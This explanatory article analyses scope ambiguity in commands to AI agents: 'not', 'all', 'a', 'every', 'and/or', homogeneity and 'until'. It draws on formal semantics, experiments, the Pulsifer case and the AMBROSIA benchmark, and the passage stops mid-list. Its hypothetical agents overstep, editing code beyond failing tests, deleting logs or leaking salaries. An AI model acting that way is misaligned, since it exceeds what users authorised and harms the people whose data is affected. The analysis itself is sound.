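# Scope ambiguity of negation, quantifiers and "only" in commands to AI

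## What is scope, and how can one command have two readings?

A sentence has a scope ambiguity when its words leave open which part of the sentence "not", "all", "a" or "only" applies to. An AI agent, a system that edits files and runs programs for a user, could take "don't delete all the logs" as permission to delete all but one, when the user wanted every log kept. An agent told to "only change the tests that fail" could also edit the program those tests check, if it took the command to limit only which tests it may change.

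Linguists call words like these operators. An operator applies its meaning to another part of the sentence, called its scope. In "Amy gave nothing to Bill", an example from Barker (2026), in *Scope*, "nothing" is in the middle of the sentence, but its meaning applies to all the rest. The sentence is true if there is no thing that Amy gave to Bill. "Nothing" is also a quantifier, an expression that indicates how many things the speaker means, like "all", "every", "some" or "two". Most operators are quantifiers, but "not" is an operator that doesn't indicate a quantity.

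The standard illustration has two quantifiers, "every farmer owns a donkey". In the notation of predicate logic its two readings are:

Surface reading: ∀x [farmer(x) → ∃y [donkey(y) ∧ owns(x, y)]]

Inverse reading: ∃y [donkey(y) ∧ ∀x [farmer(x) → owns(x, y)]]

Here ∀x means "for every x", ∃y means "there is at least one y", the arrow means "if … then", ∧ means "and", and owns(x, y) means that x owns y. The square brackets after a quantifier enclose its scope. The surface reading says that for every x, if x is a farmer, there is at least one donkey y that x owns, so ten farmers may own ten different donkeys. On the inverse reading, there is at least one donkey that every farmer owns. The surface reading is so called because "every", the operator that comes first in the sentence, takes scope over "a". The inverse reading reverses that order.

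It is surprisingly hard to prove that a sentence like this has both readings. In *Quantifier Scope in Formal Linguistics*, Ruys and Winter give formulas of the same shape for "every man admires some woman" and warn that the inverse reading is never true unless the surface reading is also true. For example, if one donkey belongs to every farmer, then every farmer owns a donkey. A speaker who accepts the sentence may therefore have only the surface reading in mind. To avoid this problem, Ruys and Winter turn to "exactly three men admire some woman". Suppose that five men each admire a woman, and that exactly three of them admire Mary. The surface reading is false, since five men admire some woman, but the inverse reading is true because of Mary. Many speakers accept the sentence in such situations, which is decent evidence that the inverse reading exists.

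Negation can create the same kind of ambiguity. Lecture slides from Saarland University give two formulas for "every student didn't pay attention": ∀x (student(x) → ¬pay-attention(x)), where ¬ means "not" and no student listened, and ¬∀x (student(x) → pay-attention(x)), where at least one student failed to listen. *Quantifier Scope Ambiguities* (É. Kiss and Pafel 2017) discusses an older example that is close to a command, "I demand that you marry no one". It can mean that the speaker demands that you stay single or, in a reading that is hardly a command, that the speaker makes no demand that you marry anyone.

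However, a sentence with two operators does not always have two readings. É. Kiss and Pafel find both scope orders in "many celebrities didn't respect John" but only the surface order in "John didn't respect many celebrities". The available readings depend on the grammar of the particular sentence, so each case has to be checked.

### From truth to compliance

The sentences about farmers and students are statements, which are true or false. Commands are neither, and the usual counterparts for them are satisfaction and violation. You satisfy "close the window" by closing it and violate it by leaving it open. In *New Foundations for Imperative Logic I* (2008), Vranas represents what a command expresses as a pair of propositions that cannot both be true, one describing the cases of satisfaction and the other the cases of violation. He needs the pair because some cases fall under neither. His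 encyclopedia entry, *Imperatives, Logic of* (2010), gives the example "if it rains, run", which nobody can satisfy or violate on a dry day.

He also observes that one imperative sentence can express several such pairs. If someone shouts "get out!" at a person who was already leaving, whether that person complied depends on whether the speaker wanted them to leave or to leave because of the order. Scope ambiguity also makes it unclear what a command demands, which must be settled before anyone can judge whether it was obeyed.

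We can compare two readings of a command with a simpler device than the pair. The permitted outcomes of a reading are all the end states that the agent could bring about without violating the command on that reading. This set does not rank violations, so if a reading protects every log, losing one log and losing all of them both fall outside the set. (Vranas sets aside "don't smoke; but if you do, at least smoke in moderation" for a similar reason.) If it matters how the agent reached an end state, for example because it deleted a log and then restored it from a backup, the description of the end state has to include that history.

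An agent is told to "send every ticket to a reviewer" when there are three support tickets and two reviewers, Ana and Ben. Each ticket can go to Ana, to Ben or to nobody, so there are 27 possible end states. The surface reading requires each ticket to go to one of the two reviewers, which allows 8 end states. The inverse reading requires a single reviewer to get all three tickets, which allows only 2: everything goes to Ana, or everything goes to Ben. Both are among the 8, so the inverse reading is the stricter one, meaning that the other reading permits every outcome it permits. An agent that sends every ticket to Ana therefore complies on either reading.

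If the command is instead "send exactly two tickets to a reviewer", neither reading is stricter than the other. On the surface reading, exactly two tickets must leave the queue, and each can go to either reviewer. On the inverse reading, one reviewer must end up with exactly two tickets, and the third can stay in the queue or go to the other reviewer. Each reading permits 12 end states, but only 6 satisfy both. Sending one ticket to Ana and one to Ben satisfies only the surface reading, while sending two to Ana and the third to Ben satisfies only the inverse reading. Sending two to Ana and leaving the third in the queue satisfies both.

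Negating the command "send every ticket to a reviewer" reverses which reading is stricter. If the user forbids what the surface reading requires, 19 of the 27 end states remain. If the user forbids what the inverse reading requires, 25 remain, including all of the 19. The inverse reading, which was stricter in the positive command, is therefore laxer in the prohibition, so the order of the operators alone does not determine which reading is stricter. Ruys and Winter use the same reversal to test statements, by putting "it is not the case that" in front, and report that speakers' judgements about the results are rather insecure. They add that such a sentence may have four further readings, in which one or both of the quantifiers take scope over the negation.

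In computational linguistics, Koller and Thater (2010, *Computing weakest readings*) order the readings of a statement by which ones follow from which, and pick out the weakest, which commit the speaker to least. A program that extracts information from a text can rely on these, because if the reading the writer intended is true, at least one of the weakest is true too. For someone following a command, the strict readings are the safe ones. Koller and Thater also found that the ordering is only partial. Their example "it is not the case that every representative of a company saw a sample" has five readings, two of them weakest, and neither of these follows from the other. Commands can likewise have more than one strictest reading, as the "exactly two tickets" case does.

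### Where the second reading comes from

The puzzle for a theory of grammar is that "every farmer owns a donkey" has one string of words and, as far as anyone can see, one grammatical structure. Barker calls quantifier raising the dominant answer "by a wide margin". Robert May introduced it in 1977. He proposed that behind the audible sentence there is a further level of structure, logical form, at which quantifiers silently move to the front of the clause. Each leaves behind a trace that works like a variable in logic. Moving both quantifiers out of the donkey sentence leaves "x owns y", with "every farmer" and "a donkey" stacked in front. Since either can land on the outside, the one audible sentence corresponds to two hidden structures:

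[every farmer]x [a donkey]y [x owns y]

[a donkey]y [every farmer]x [x owns y]

Hidden movement seems less odd given that English moves some words audibly. In "I know who Amy saw", "who" comes at the front of its clause even though it is the object of "saw". In May's 1985 revision of the theory, a single hidden structure can support both orders of scope.

Robin Cooper's 1983 alternative replaces the hidden movement with a store of quantifiers. We build the sentence's meaning from its smallest parts. When we reach "a donkey", we put a variable y in its place and set the quantifier aside in the store. We do the same with "every farmer", using x. Once the clause is complete, we have "x owns y" and two quantifiers in the store. We then take them out and apply them one at a time. The store has no internal order, so either can come out first, and the one that comes out last gets the wider scope.

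Large computer grammars mostly leave the order open instead. The program records the pieces of meaning that all the readings share, together with the constraints on which piece must contain which, and lists the individual readings only if something later requires them. Koller, Regneri and Thater (2008) explain the technique in *Regular tree grammars as a formalism for scope underspecification*. It allows the program to use context to rule out readings before spelling any of them out. An agent can keep a command in this form only until it acts. Barker notes that programming languages get by without anything like the scope-taking of natural language, and once an agent has turned the English into a line of code that deletes particular files, it has settled on one order.

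A sentence can have so many readings that one would want to avoid listing them. Koller and colleagues worked with the Rondane treebank, a collection of grammatically analysed sentences about tourism. Of its 999 sentence representations, 950 had fewer than 650,000 scope analyses. The remaining 49, about 5%, had at least that many, and the most ambiguous sentence had about 4.5 trillion. The median was 56. Even a sentence that looks simple can have many analyses. Pinkal and Koller (2005), in their *Semantic Theory* lectures, cite "but that would give us all day Tuesday to be there", for which a large grammar of English produces about 65,000.

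Nobody who hears the sentence about Tuesday notices so many analyses, largely because most of them are duplicates. "There is a representative and there is a company" means the same as "there is a company and there is a representative", so swapping two neighbouring "a"s changes the formula but not the meaning. One Rondane sentence, about campers who put up their tents "in the lee of a small hillside", has six quantifiers according to the grammar, a total that seems to require counting "we" and every phrase with "the". The sentence has 480 analyses but only two meanings. For the 950 sentences with fewer than 650,000 analyses, merging equivalent analyses leaves a median of 8 per sentence.

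People still notice fewer than eight readings, partly because some readings are implausible. Ruys and Winter discuss "some inhabitant of every midwestern city participated". Its surface reading requires a single person who lives in all the cities at once, and many speakers judge the sentence to be unambiguous, with only the inverse reading. Similarly, nobody told to "open a log from every server" looks for a single log that came from all the servers. Ruys and Winter are wary of such judgements because a reading can seem absent when it is merely implausible. Barker goes further and describes scope-taking as almost impossible for an untrained native speaker to perceive. If that is right, users who type an ambiguous command will mostly not realise it is ambiguous, so they can't be expected to guard against the other reading.

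### What scope does not settle

Software teams also use "scope" in a different sense, for the limits of a job, as when someone calls a request "out of scope". A clearer name for this is the task boundary, the limit of what the user has authorised the agent to do. Suppose an agent is told not to delete all the logs and then deletes an old database. The instruction is only about logs, whichever way "not" and "all" are ordered, so a user who objects is objecting that the agent had no authority to touch the database. A rough test is to write out the readings and ask which one the user meant. If the answer would end the dispute, the dispute was about scope. The tests command can raise both problems, since the user may never have authorised changes to the program even if some reading of the sentence does not rule them out.

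People also confuse scope with domain, the set that "all" ranges over. In the logs command, that set could be the logs in the current folder or the logs on the whole machine. É. Kiss and Pafel add "in a given domain" after each noun when they paraphrase both readings of "some man danced with every woman", because fixing the order of the quantifiers does not fix the domain. With two orders and two candidate domains, the logs command already has four sets of permitted outcomes.

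The two questions are separate, but they interact. Say there are three logs in the folder and three hundred on the machine. If the command forbids deleting any log, the larger domain makes it stricter, because the agent must leave three hundred files alone instead of three. If the command only forbids deleting the last remaining log, the larger domain makes it less strict, because the agent may empty the folder as long as one log survives elsewhere on the machine. An agent that always assumes the larger set in order to be careful would therefore be reckless on the second reading.

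## Does "don't delete all the logs" protect every log or at least one?

Suppose a folder holds three logs, A, B and C. An agent can delete or keep each of them, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible end states. The two readings of "don't delete all the logs" are:

Surface reading: ¬∀x [log(x) → delete(x)]

Inverse reading: ∀x [log(x) → ¬delete(x)]

Here delete(x) means that the agent deletes x. On the surface reading, the agent must not delete every log, which rules out the empty folder but permits the other 7 end states. The inverse reading is stricter. The agent must not delete any log, so the only permitted end state is the one in which A, B and C all survive. From here on, "not all" and "none" are clearer names for the two readings, because "surface" and "inverse" swap when "all" comes before "not".

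An agent that deletes nothing complies under both readings so far. But people who say "not all" often suggest "some" without literally saying it, which is called an implicature. Denying a strong term such as "always" or "all" suggests that the weaker one, "sometimes" or "some", holds. Feng and Cho (2019), in *Asymmetries Between Direct and Indirect Scalar Implicatures in Second Language Acquisition*, give the example "John doesn't always drink coffee", which suggests that he sometimes does.

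If a user says "we're out of disk space, but don't delete all the logs", then presumably some logs should go. Under the "not all" reading, this leaves 6 end states, the ones with one or two surviving logs. It rules out the end state with three surviving logs, which satisfied both literal readings, so the agent can no longer satisfy both the "none" reading and the "not all, but some" reading.

An implicature is weaker than a literal meaning because the speaker can take it back without contradiction, as in "don't delete all the logs, and in fact don't delete any". Its strength also varies with context. Without the remark about disk space, the user may only be suggesting that the agent is free to delete some logs, in which case keeping all three is fine and the count returns to 7. The count is 6 only when something in the conversation besides the command itself calls for deletion.

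"All" can also mean "all at once". An engineer who knows that a huge deletion will freeze the disk might say "don't delete all the logs" and want the agent to work in batches. This reading is even laxer than the "not all" reading because it allows all 8 end states, including the empty folder. If simultaneous deletions count as one step, there are 13 ways to empty a folder of three logs: 1 in a single step, 6 in two steps and 6 in three. The "all at once" reading forbids only the single-step way.

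### "The logs", "all the logs" and "any logs"

Small changes to the noun phrase can make a large difference to what the command protects. The table shows how many end states each version permits for the folder of three logs, ignoring implicatures. The "usual" readings are based mostly on linguists' judgements about English.

| Command | Usual reading | Permitted | Another reading | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
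| Don't delete the logs | none | 1 | not all, if only an empty folder would matter | 7 |
| Don't delete all the logs | not all | 7 | none | 1 |
| Don't delete every log | not all | 7 | none | 1 |
| Don't delete any logs | none | 1 | – | – |
| Don't delete a log | none | 1 | one particular log is off limits | 4 |

"Every log" differs from "all the logs" in one respect. "Every" applies to things one by one, while "all" can also take them as a group, so the "all at once" reading comes more easily with "all". "Any" in this use has to stay inside the scope of the negation, which is why "don't delete any logs" is so dependable. (With a stressed "just", as in "don't delete just any log", it means something else: choose carefully.)

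"Don't delete a log" has an unusual second reading in which the user means a particular log, say B. The agent may then keep or delete each of A and C, which gives 4 end states. If the agent doesn't know which log the user means, it must keep all three to be sure of complying.

"Delete the logs" and "delete all the logs" seem to demand the same thing, but their negations differ. A plural phrase with "the" means roughly "all" in a positive sentence and "none" in a negative one, a pattern linguists call homogeneity. *Interpreting plural predication* (Križ and Spector, 2020) gives the example "Mary didn't read the books on the reading list", which conveys that she read none of them, or nearly none. "Mary didn't read all the books on the reading list" is true if she left even one unread.

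Their explanation is that "the books" leaves open how many books the sentence is about, so the sentence has several candidate meanings. In the simplest version there are two, "at least one of the books" and "all of the books". The sentence is true if it is true on every candidate, false if it is false on every candidate, and otherwise neither. For the logs, the steps are:

1. "The agent deleted the logs" has the candidates "it deleted at least one" and "it deleted all". Both are true only if it deleted all three.
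2. "The agent didn't delete the logs" has the candidates "it didn't delete even one" and "it didn't delete all". Both are true only if it deleted none.
3. If the agent deleted just A, the candidates disagree in both cases, so neither sentence is true and neither is false.

An agent that has deleted one log of three can't truthfully report "I deleted the logs" or "I didn't delete the logs". Adding "all" removes the problem because "I deleted all the logs" can only mean that the agent deleted every log, and the negation of that is just that it didn't delete every log.

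In an older proposal by Manfred Krifka, the listener picks the strongest candidate that fits what everyone already knows. This gives the same results for the sentences above, but not for "exactly one student read the books", where neither candidate is stronger. People usually take that sentence to mean that one student read all the books and the others read none, which is the result of requiring both candidates to be true. "Give exactly one contractor access to the logs" should likewise mean that one contractor gets access to all the logs and the others get access to none.

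Križ and Spector borrow another idea from Sophia Malamud, that the purpose of the conversation filters the candidates. In her example, Mary has driven off leaving a few of her many windows open, and a storm is coming. She can say "the windows aren't closed", although most of them are, because even a few open windows mean she has to go back. Here a negated "the" phrase means "not all". The same reading should be possible with logs. If a monitoring program crashes whenever the log folder is empty, and the user says "don't delete the logs, the monitor will crash", keeping one log may be enough.

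Malamud's own way of combining the candidates gives the wrong reading for ordinary negation, though. With three books, her most informative candidates for "Mary didn't read the books" are that she didn't read the first, that she didn't read the second, and that she didn't read the third. Malamud joins them with "or", which yields only that Mary left at least one book unread. Križ and Spector need "and" to get the reading that she read none of them.

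In a rival family of theories, "the logs" literally means "at least one of the logs". Negating that gives "none" immediately, but these theories then have to explain why the positive sentence means "all". For the plain command "don't delete the logs", all the theories lead to the same advice, which is to leave every log alone.

### Can "don't delete all the logs" really mean "none"?

"Don't delete all the logs" can protect every log, but this reading seems hard to get in English, and linguists disagree about sentences of this type. É. Kiss and Pafel find only the surface order in "John didn't respect many celebrities". *Scope ambiguities*, a LibreTexts textbook chapter by Paul Kroeger, finds both orders in the very similar "I did not find many valuable books". In Kroeger's example, a library with 600 valuable books catches fire, and the librarian finds 300 of them afterwards. There are then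 many valuable books that the librarian did not find, but it is false that the librarian did not find many. If you can hear the sentence as true in this situation, you have the inverse reading.

The test has to be different with "all" because whenever the "none" reading is true, the other reading is true too, as with the inverse reading of the donkey sentence. The two readings differ in truth only when some logs are gone and some remain, so the test is whether anyone rejects "the agent didn't delete all the logs" in that situation.

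Kim (2017), a master's thesis at the University of California, Los Angeles, describes tests in which Korean speakers split over the equivalent of "the boy didn't eat every cookie" when the boy had eaten some of the cookies. Some call the sentence true. Others don't, so for them it must mean that he ate none. One hypothesis is that the two groups' grammars differ in where the verb ends up in the sentence. Japanese speakers learning English face a related difficulty, since they have to learn that "not every" is a possible reading. An agent with users around the world will probably have some who take "don't delete all the logs" to protect every log, even if few native English speakers would read it that way.

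The same misunderstanding can also arise in more ordinary ways. A user who sees an agent about to run a command that empties the folder may shout "don't delete all the logs!" to stop it. The user is describing the plan they object to, and their words are little evidence of how many logs they would be happy to lose. Or "all" may just emphasize that there are a lot of logs, as in "don't delete all those logs, I need them". I'd guess that these uses cause more of the trouble in English than the inverse reading does, but the experiments don't establish this.

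When "all" comes before "not", the "none" reading becomes much easier to get. The standard example is the proverb "all that glitters is not gold":

Surface reading: ∀x [glitters(x) → ¬gold(x)]

Inverse reading: ¬∀x [glitters(x) → gold(x)]

The proverb "All that glitters is not gold" is meant in the inverse sense, that some glittering things are not gold. A joke argument applies it to a glittering rock and concludes that the rock can't be gold. That conclusion follows only on the surface reading, that nothing that glitters is gold. LibreTexts reports that many speakers never notice the ambiguity and that they generally prefer the "not all" reading in sentences like this. But the chapter also lists real sentences that mean "none", including "all external storage devices are not being detected as drives". That sentence resembles a bug report, the kind of text people paste into requests to an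 agent.

In *Using world knowledge to interpret quantifier-scope ambiguity* (2023), Attali, Scontras and colleagues study similar sentences, such as "every vote doesn't count", and find that expectations about the world help explain which reading people choose. Such expectations help little with a rule like "all contractors may not delete logs", because a company could sensibly bar every contractor from deleting logs or allow only some of them to.

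### "And", "or" and De Morgan's laws

For a folder with only A and B in it, "all the logs" amounts to "A and B", and "any log" amounts to "A or B". Negation therefore creates the same choice with "and" and "or" as it does with quantifiers. Two equivalences named after the nineteenth-century logician Augustus De Morgan describe how they interact:

¬(A ∧ B) is equivalent to ¬A ∨ ¬B

¬(A ∨ B) is equivalent to ¬A ∧ ¬B

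Here A means "the agent deletes A", and ∨ means "or", including when both sides are true. With two logs, there are four possible end states. The first line permits three of them, ruling out only the loss of both logs. The second permits only the one in which both logs survive.

De Morgan's laws relate formulas to each other but don't determine which formula an English sentence expresses. "Don't delete A and B" may mean ¬(A ∧ B), which lawyers call the joint reading and which permits 3 end states. It may also be short for "don't delete A and don't delete B", the distributive reading, which permits 1. Likewise, "don't delete A or B" usually permits 1 end state, but it can be short for "don't delete A, or don't delete B", which permits 3. That reading needs quite strong support from context.

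In *Default biases in the interpretation of English negation, conjunction, and disjunction*, Jasbi, Bermudez and Davidson (2023) asked 149 English speakers which of six cards "doesn't have a cat and dog". Participants had a clear bias towards reading "not A or B" as "neither", but no corresponding bias towards reading "not A and B" as "not both".

Tobia, Egbert and Lee (2023), in *Triangulating Ordinary Meaning*, extended the experiment to lists of three. They analysed the answers of 367 people, each of whom saw 15 cards and selected every card that fitted a description. Some people's cards showed a cat, a dog, an elephant and a turtle in all possible combinations, and others saw the same arrangement of cutlery, a plate and shoes. On the joint reading of "this card does not have a cat, dog, and elephant", 13 cards fit. On the distributive reading, only the card with nothing but a turtle does.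 The results were:

| Wording | Distributive | Joint | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| not A, B, or C | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| not A, B, and C | 38% | 50% | 12% |

The joint figure is probably somewhat low, because a joint reader had to pick 13 cards without a mistake. Even the wording "does not have all three of" got only 76% joint answers. Even so, a user who writes "don't delete A, B, and C" can't predict how a reader will interpret it, while "or" produced no disagreement.

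Tobia and colleagues also searched a collection of American newspaper articles with over a billion words. They found "not drink and drive" 299 times and "not drink or drive" once, while "not drink or smoke" came up 107 times and "not drink and smoke" twice. Writers apparently use "and" for things that are dangerous together and "or" for things that are bad separately. "Don't drink and drive" is a slogan, so its count is weak evidence of how people form new sentences. In a broader study, *Scope Ambiguity Resolution of Negated Connectives in English Corpora*, Wells, Waldon and Schneider (2025) annotated several hundred negated "and" and "or" phrases, and their initial results agree with the experiments.

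Homogeneity is plausibly part of the reason so many people read "not A, B, and C" as "none". According to WikiProjectMed's *Homogeneity (linguistics)*, it also occurs with phrases joined by "and" and with bare plurals such as "logs". "A and B" then behaves like "the logs", so it means both in a positive sentence and neither in a negative one. Adding "both" has the same effect as adding "all", so "don't delete both A and B" forbids deleting the pair but allows deleting one of them.

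### *Pulsifer v. United States*

The difference between the joint and distributive readings decided a criminal case in the Supreme Court's *Pulsifer v. United States* (2024). Federal law lets judges ignore the mandatory minimum sentence for certain drug crimes if the defendant meets five conditions. One of them is that the defendant "does not have":

- (A) more than 4 criminal history points, leaving out points from 1-point offences;
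- (B) a prior 3-point offence; and
- (C) a prior 2-point violent offence.

The points come from federal sentencing guidelines, which generally give 3 points for a past prison sentence of more than 13 months and 2 points for one of at least 60 days. Mark Pulsifer pleaded guilty to distributing methamphetamine and faced at least 15 years. His two 3-point offences gave him B, and their total of six points gave him A. He did not have C.

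Like the three logs, the three items give 8 combinations. Pulsifer argued for the joint reading, under which only a defendant with all three items is ineligible, so 7 combinations leave a defendant eligible. The government argued for the distributive reading, under which any one item disqualifies a defendant, so only 1 combination does. According to figures the dissent cites, about 66% of drug offenders would be eligible on Pulsifer's reading and about 44% on the government's.

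The government won by six votes to three. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, accepted that both readings are grammatical. Pulsifer in effect puts brackets around the list, "does not have (A, B, and C)", just as the brackets in 5 − (2 + 1) mean that you add before you subtract. The government leaves the brackets out and applies "does not have" to each item in turn. "Don't drink and drive" rules out only the combination, but a hospital patient told "don't eat, drink, and smoke" for 12 hours before a procedure is being told to avoid all three. The majority attributed the difference to content, since drinking and driving are usually dangerous only in combination, whereas eating alone can spoil the procedure.

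The majority therefore chose between the readings by looking at A, B and C themselves. A defendant with a 3-point offence and a 2-point violent offence has at least five points, which is more than four. Anyone with B and C therefore also has A, so one of the 8 combinations can't occur. On Pulsifer's reading this makes A useless, because deleting it from the law would leave the same people eligible. The majority also found the effects of his reading perverse, since a defendant with several violent 3-point offences could qualify just because they lacked a 2-point one.

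Justice Neil Gorsuch argued in dissent that the combination is possible. The guidelines don't count points from sufficiently old convictions, so someone could have B and C on their record and still have four points or fewer. The majority replied that a conviction that adds no points isn't a "3-point offence". The argument was now about the definition of a term in the sentencing guidelines rather than about "not" and "and".

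Gorsuch also pointed out that Congress used "or" in three neighbouring conditions when it wanted a single item to disqualify someone, and that the government had conceded in lower courts that the joint reading was the most natural. He cited a survey in which the largest share of ordinary Americans chose the joint reading. The survey came from a brief filed by Thomas Lee, who co-wrote *Triangulating Ordinary Meaning*, and others. Gorsuch also thought that courts should read criminal laws strictly, in the defendant's favour. The majority answered that this rule applies only to real ambiguity, and that the context had left just one plausible reading.

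I think the majority's weakest claim is that "or" would have led to the same dispute in reverse. Its example is a chef who orders food when the restaurant "does not have meat, produce, or bread", and who surely orders when any one of them runs out. The example does show that context can change how people read "or". But everyone in the card experiment read "or" the same way, so it would have been a much safer choice for the drafters.

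An agent can ask, as the majority did, whether each act does harm alone or only in combination. "Don't restart the main server and the standby" is probably joint, forbidding only restarting both at the same time, since one of them has to stay up. Restarting them an hour apart would probably be fine. "Don't delete the invoices and the contracts" is probably distributive, forbidding the deletion of either. The question helps only if the agent knows what the servers and documents are for.

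### "Because" and "until"

Negation can also apply to a reason or a time. "Don't deploy because the tests pass" has these two readings:

- Don't [deploy because the tests pass]. Passing tests must not be the agent's reason for deploying.
- [Don't deploy] because the tests pass. The agent must not deploy, and the passing tests are why.

Most people would mean the first, as a warning that passing tests aren't enough. The second makes sense if someone has planted a bug to check that the tests catch it, though it sounds perverse otherwise. Changing "pass" to "fail" reverses the preference, because in "don't deploy because the tests fail" the failing tests are obviously the reason to hold back.

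To compare the outcomes each reading permits, we have to count the agent's reason as part of the outcome. There are three possibilities: no deployment, deployment because the tests pass, and deployment for some other reason, such as a manager's approval. The first reading rules out only deployment because the tests pass, while the second rules out any deployment and is therefore stricter. The first reading is also hard to enforce, because if the tests pass and the manager approves, the deployment looks the same whichever was the agent's reason.

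"Don't restart until all jobs finish" normally means that the agent should not restart while any job is still running. If three jobs finish at one, two and three o'clock, the earliest permitted restart is at three. The result is the same if "all" takes scope over "not", because "for each job, don't restart until it finishes" also gives three o'clock. Like "not all", the command also carries an implicature, in this case that a restart after three is allowed or even expected.

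On the other reading, the negation covers all of "restart until all jobs finish", so the command forbids restarting over and over until the jobs are done. This is far-fetched for "restart", but more plausible for "don't retry until all jobs succeed". Once every job has succeeded, there is nothing left to retry, so the user more likely means that the agent should give up at some point.

### Wordings that leave one reading

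In their handbook on ambiguity, *From Contract Drafting to Software Specification* (2003), Berry, Kamsties and Krieger list "all", "any" and "a" among the words that cause trouble in specifications and contracts. They also describe readers who take the first meaning that comes to mind and never notice another. Writers miss other meanings in the same way, so habitually using safe wordings is more reliable than hunting for ambiguous ones.

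For the folder of three logs, "delete no logs" and "keep every log" each permit 1 end state, while "keep at least one log" permits 7. This last wording settles the scope but leaves open whether the agent should delete anything. "Delete exactly two of the three logs" requires deletion and permits 3 end states, and "delete A and B, and keep C" permits only 1. An engineer worried that deleting the logs all at once will freeze the disk should write "delete the logs one at a time".

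With a list, "delete neither A nor B" protects both. In the card experiment, 98% of people gave "neither … nor" the distributive reading. To forbid only deleting both, "keep at least one of A and B" is better than any sentence with "not" and "and". The two readings of "because" can be written separately as "passing tests are not a sufficient reason to deploy" and "the tests pass, so don't deploy". An instruction with "until" can be made clear by putting the events in order, as in "wait for the last job to finish, then restart".

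"No" is this dependable only in a simple command. É. Kiss and Pafel's example "I demand that you marry no one" is ambiguous because "no one" can take scope over "demand", and "I require you to delete no logs" has the same structure. On the unwanted reading, the user doesn't require the agent to delete any logs, and the agent may delete all three.

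## When a command says "a", "each" or "every", how many things are meant?

A command that combines "a" with "every" can have two readings, even without a "not". Suppose a user with three databases types "create a backup for every database". The agent could make one file containing all three, or a separate file for each.

Surface reading: ∃y [backup(y) ∧ ∀x [database(x) → covers(y, x)]]

Inverse reading: ∀x [database(x) → ∃y [backup(y) ∧ covers(y, x)]]

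Here covers(y, x) means that y contains a copy of x, and the agent must make the formula true. The surface reading requires a single backup that covers every database. The inverse reading requires every database to be covered by some backup, and databases may share one.

If the agent puts each of the three databases in exactly one file, it can group them in 5 ways: all in one file, two in one file and the third in another (3 ways), or each in its own file. The stricter surface reading permits only the first, while the inverse reading permits all 5, so a single shared backup file satisfies both.

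A user who pictured three files may still be annoyed to get one. Perhaps they want to restore the orders database without touching the customers database, or to hand the stock file to a supplier. This requirement is stronger than the inverse reading, because each database must have a backup that covers nothing else. Only 1 of the 5 groupings meets it, the one with three separate files. The requirement comes from the purpose of the backups, and the order of "a" and "every" doesn't express it. If there is enough disk space, the agent can avoid the choice by making four files, one shared and three separate.

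"Remove a user from every group" has the same structure, but a mistake does more harm. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara all belong to three groups (billing, staging and production), and the agent removes exactly one person from each group. On the surface reading, one person loses all three memberships and the other two lose none, so there are 3 possible outcomes. On the inverse reading, the agent chooses separately for each group, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. In 3 of these the same person is removed from all three groups, in 18 two people lose memberships, and in 6 each person loses one.

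Removing Ana from every group satisfies both readings, as the shared backup did, but it is a bad default. If the user wanted to free one place in each group, the agent could have left everyone in two groups, but it removed all of Ana's access instead. If the user meant a single person, they almost certainly had someone particular in mind, such as an employee who has just left, and working out the scope doesn't tell the agent who that is. If it was Ben, only one of the 27 end states is right, and the agent has removed the wrong person while Ben keeps all his access.

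"Each" suggests one thing apiece more strongly than "every" does, so "create a backup for each database" sounds more like a request for separate files. It could still mean one file shared by all the databases.

### Groups and numbers

"Send the managers a report" can call for one report or several, even without "each" or "every". On a collective reading, the verb applies to the managers as a group, so the agent sends the group one report. On a distributive reading, the verb applies to each manager separately, as if the sentence contained a silent "each", and the reports may differ. Some verbs allow only one reading. "Gather" is collective because you can gather the managers but not a single manager, while "wake" is distributive because people wake up individually.

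One report sent to all the managers satisfies both readings, since each manager then has a report. But suppose the report lists salaries, and each manager should see only their own team's. The shared report would show every manager every team's salaries. Three separate reports would not fit the collective reading, but they would harm nobody. An agent that looks only for an outcome that fits both readings would send the shared report and leak the salaries.

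When a command specifies an amount, it may be impossible to satisfy both readings. "Give the three teams 600 gigabytes of storage" means 600 gigabytes in total on the collective reading and 1,800 on the distributive one, where each team gets 600. No allocation adds up to both totals, so neither reading is stricter than the other.

Both readings of "Delete two files from every folder" remove two files from each folder, so they differ only in which files can be deleted. On the inverse reading, the agent can choose any two files in each folder. On the surface reading, it must delete the same two from every folder. If three folders each hold five files, with the same five names in each, both readings delete six files. Each folder has 10 possible pairs, so there are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 ways to comply on the inverse reading, but only 10 on the surface reading. The surface reading is possible only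 if files with the same name count as the same file, since otherwise a file in one folder can't also be deleted from the others. "Delete two files from the folders" is riskier because it can also mean two files in total.

An agent should treat a number in a deletion command as exact. Strictly speaking, "Delete two files" can mean "delete at least two", just as someone with five children has two. An agent that deleted all five files in a folder would then have followed the command, but no user would accept that.

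The following wordings avoid most of these problems:

| Ambiguous command | To get one shared thing or total | To get one for each |
|---|---|---|
| Create a backup for every database | Create one backup file that contains all the databases | Create a separate backup file for each database |
| Remove a user from every group | Remove Ben from every group | Remove one user from each group, not necessarily the same one |
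| Send the managers a report | Write one report and send it to all the managers | Write a separate report for each manager |
| Delete two files from the folders | Delete two files in total | Delete two files from each folder, six in total |

Moving "for each database" to the front of the command fixes the order of the operators, but the command still literally permits a shared file, so the word "separate" is worth keeping. The word "different" can be too strict. For example, "Remove a different user from each group" forbids removing the same user from more than one group, which permits only 6 of the 27 end states.

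### AMBROSIA: questions with two correct queries

An agent has to turn a command into code before it can act. *AMBROSIA* (Saparina and Lapata, 2024) tests how language models handle "each" and "every" at that step by having them translate ambiguous English questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The test is clear because anyone can run the resulting query and see which reading the model chose.

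The difficulty was to build databases in which the questions stay ambiguous. If no class were common to all the gyms in a database, for example, a query for the common classes would return nothing, and a model could reasonably drop that reading. For scope ambiguity, Saparina and Lapata worked as follows:

1. They wrote a template in which each of several things has many components, and one component is common to many of them. OpenChat, a small language model, filled it in for areas such as healthcare and banking. One result was gyms that offer classes, with yoga in common.
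2. They discarded unsuitable ideas by hand. Across all the types of ambiguity in the benchmark, they kept 881 of 1,883.
3. OpenChat wrote the SQL that creates the tables and fills them with a few rows. After automatic checks and another review by hand, 846 databases remained.
4. A program generated a query for each reading and ran both, to make sure that each returned something and that the results differed.
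5. Annotators who were native English speakers and knew about databases wrote the ambiguous question, along with a clear version of each reading.

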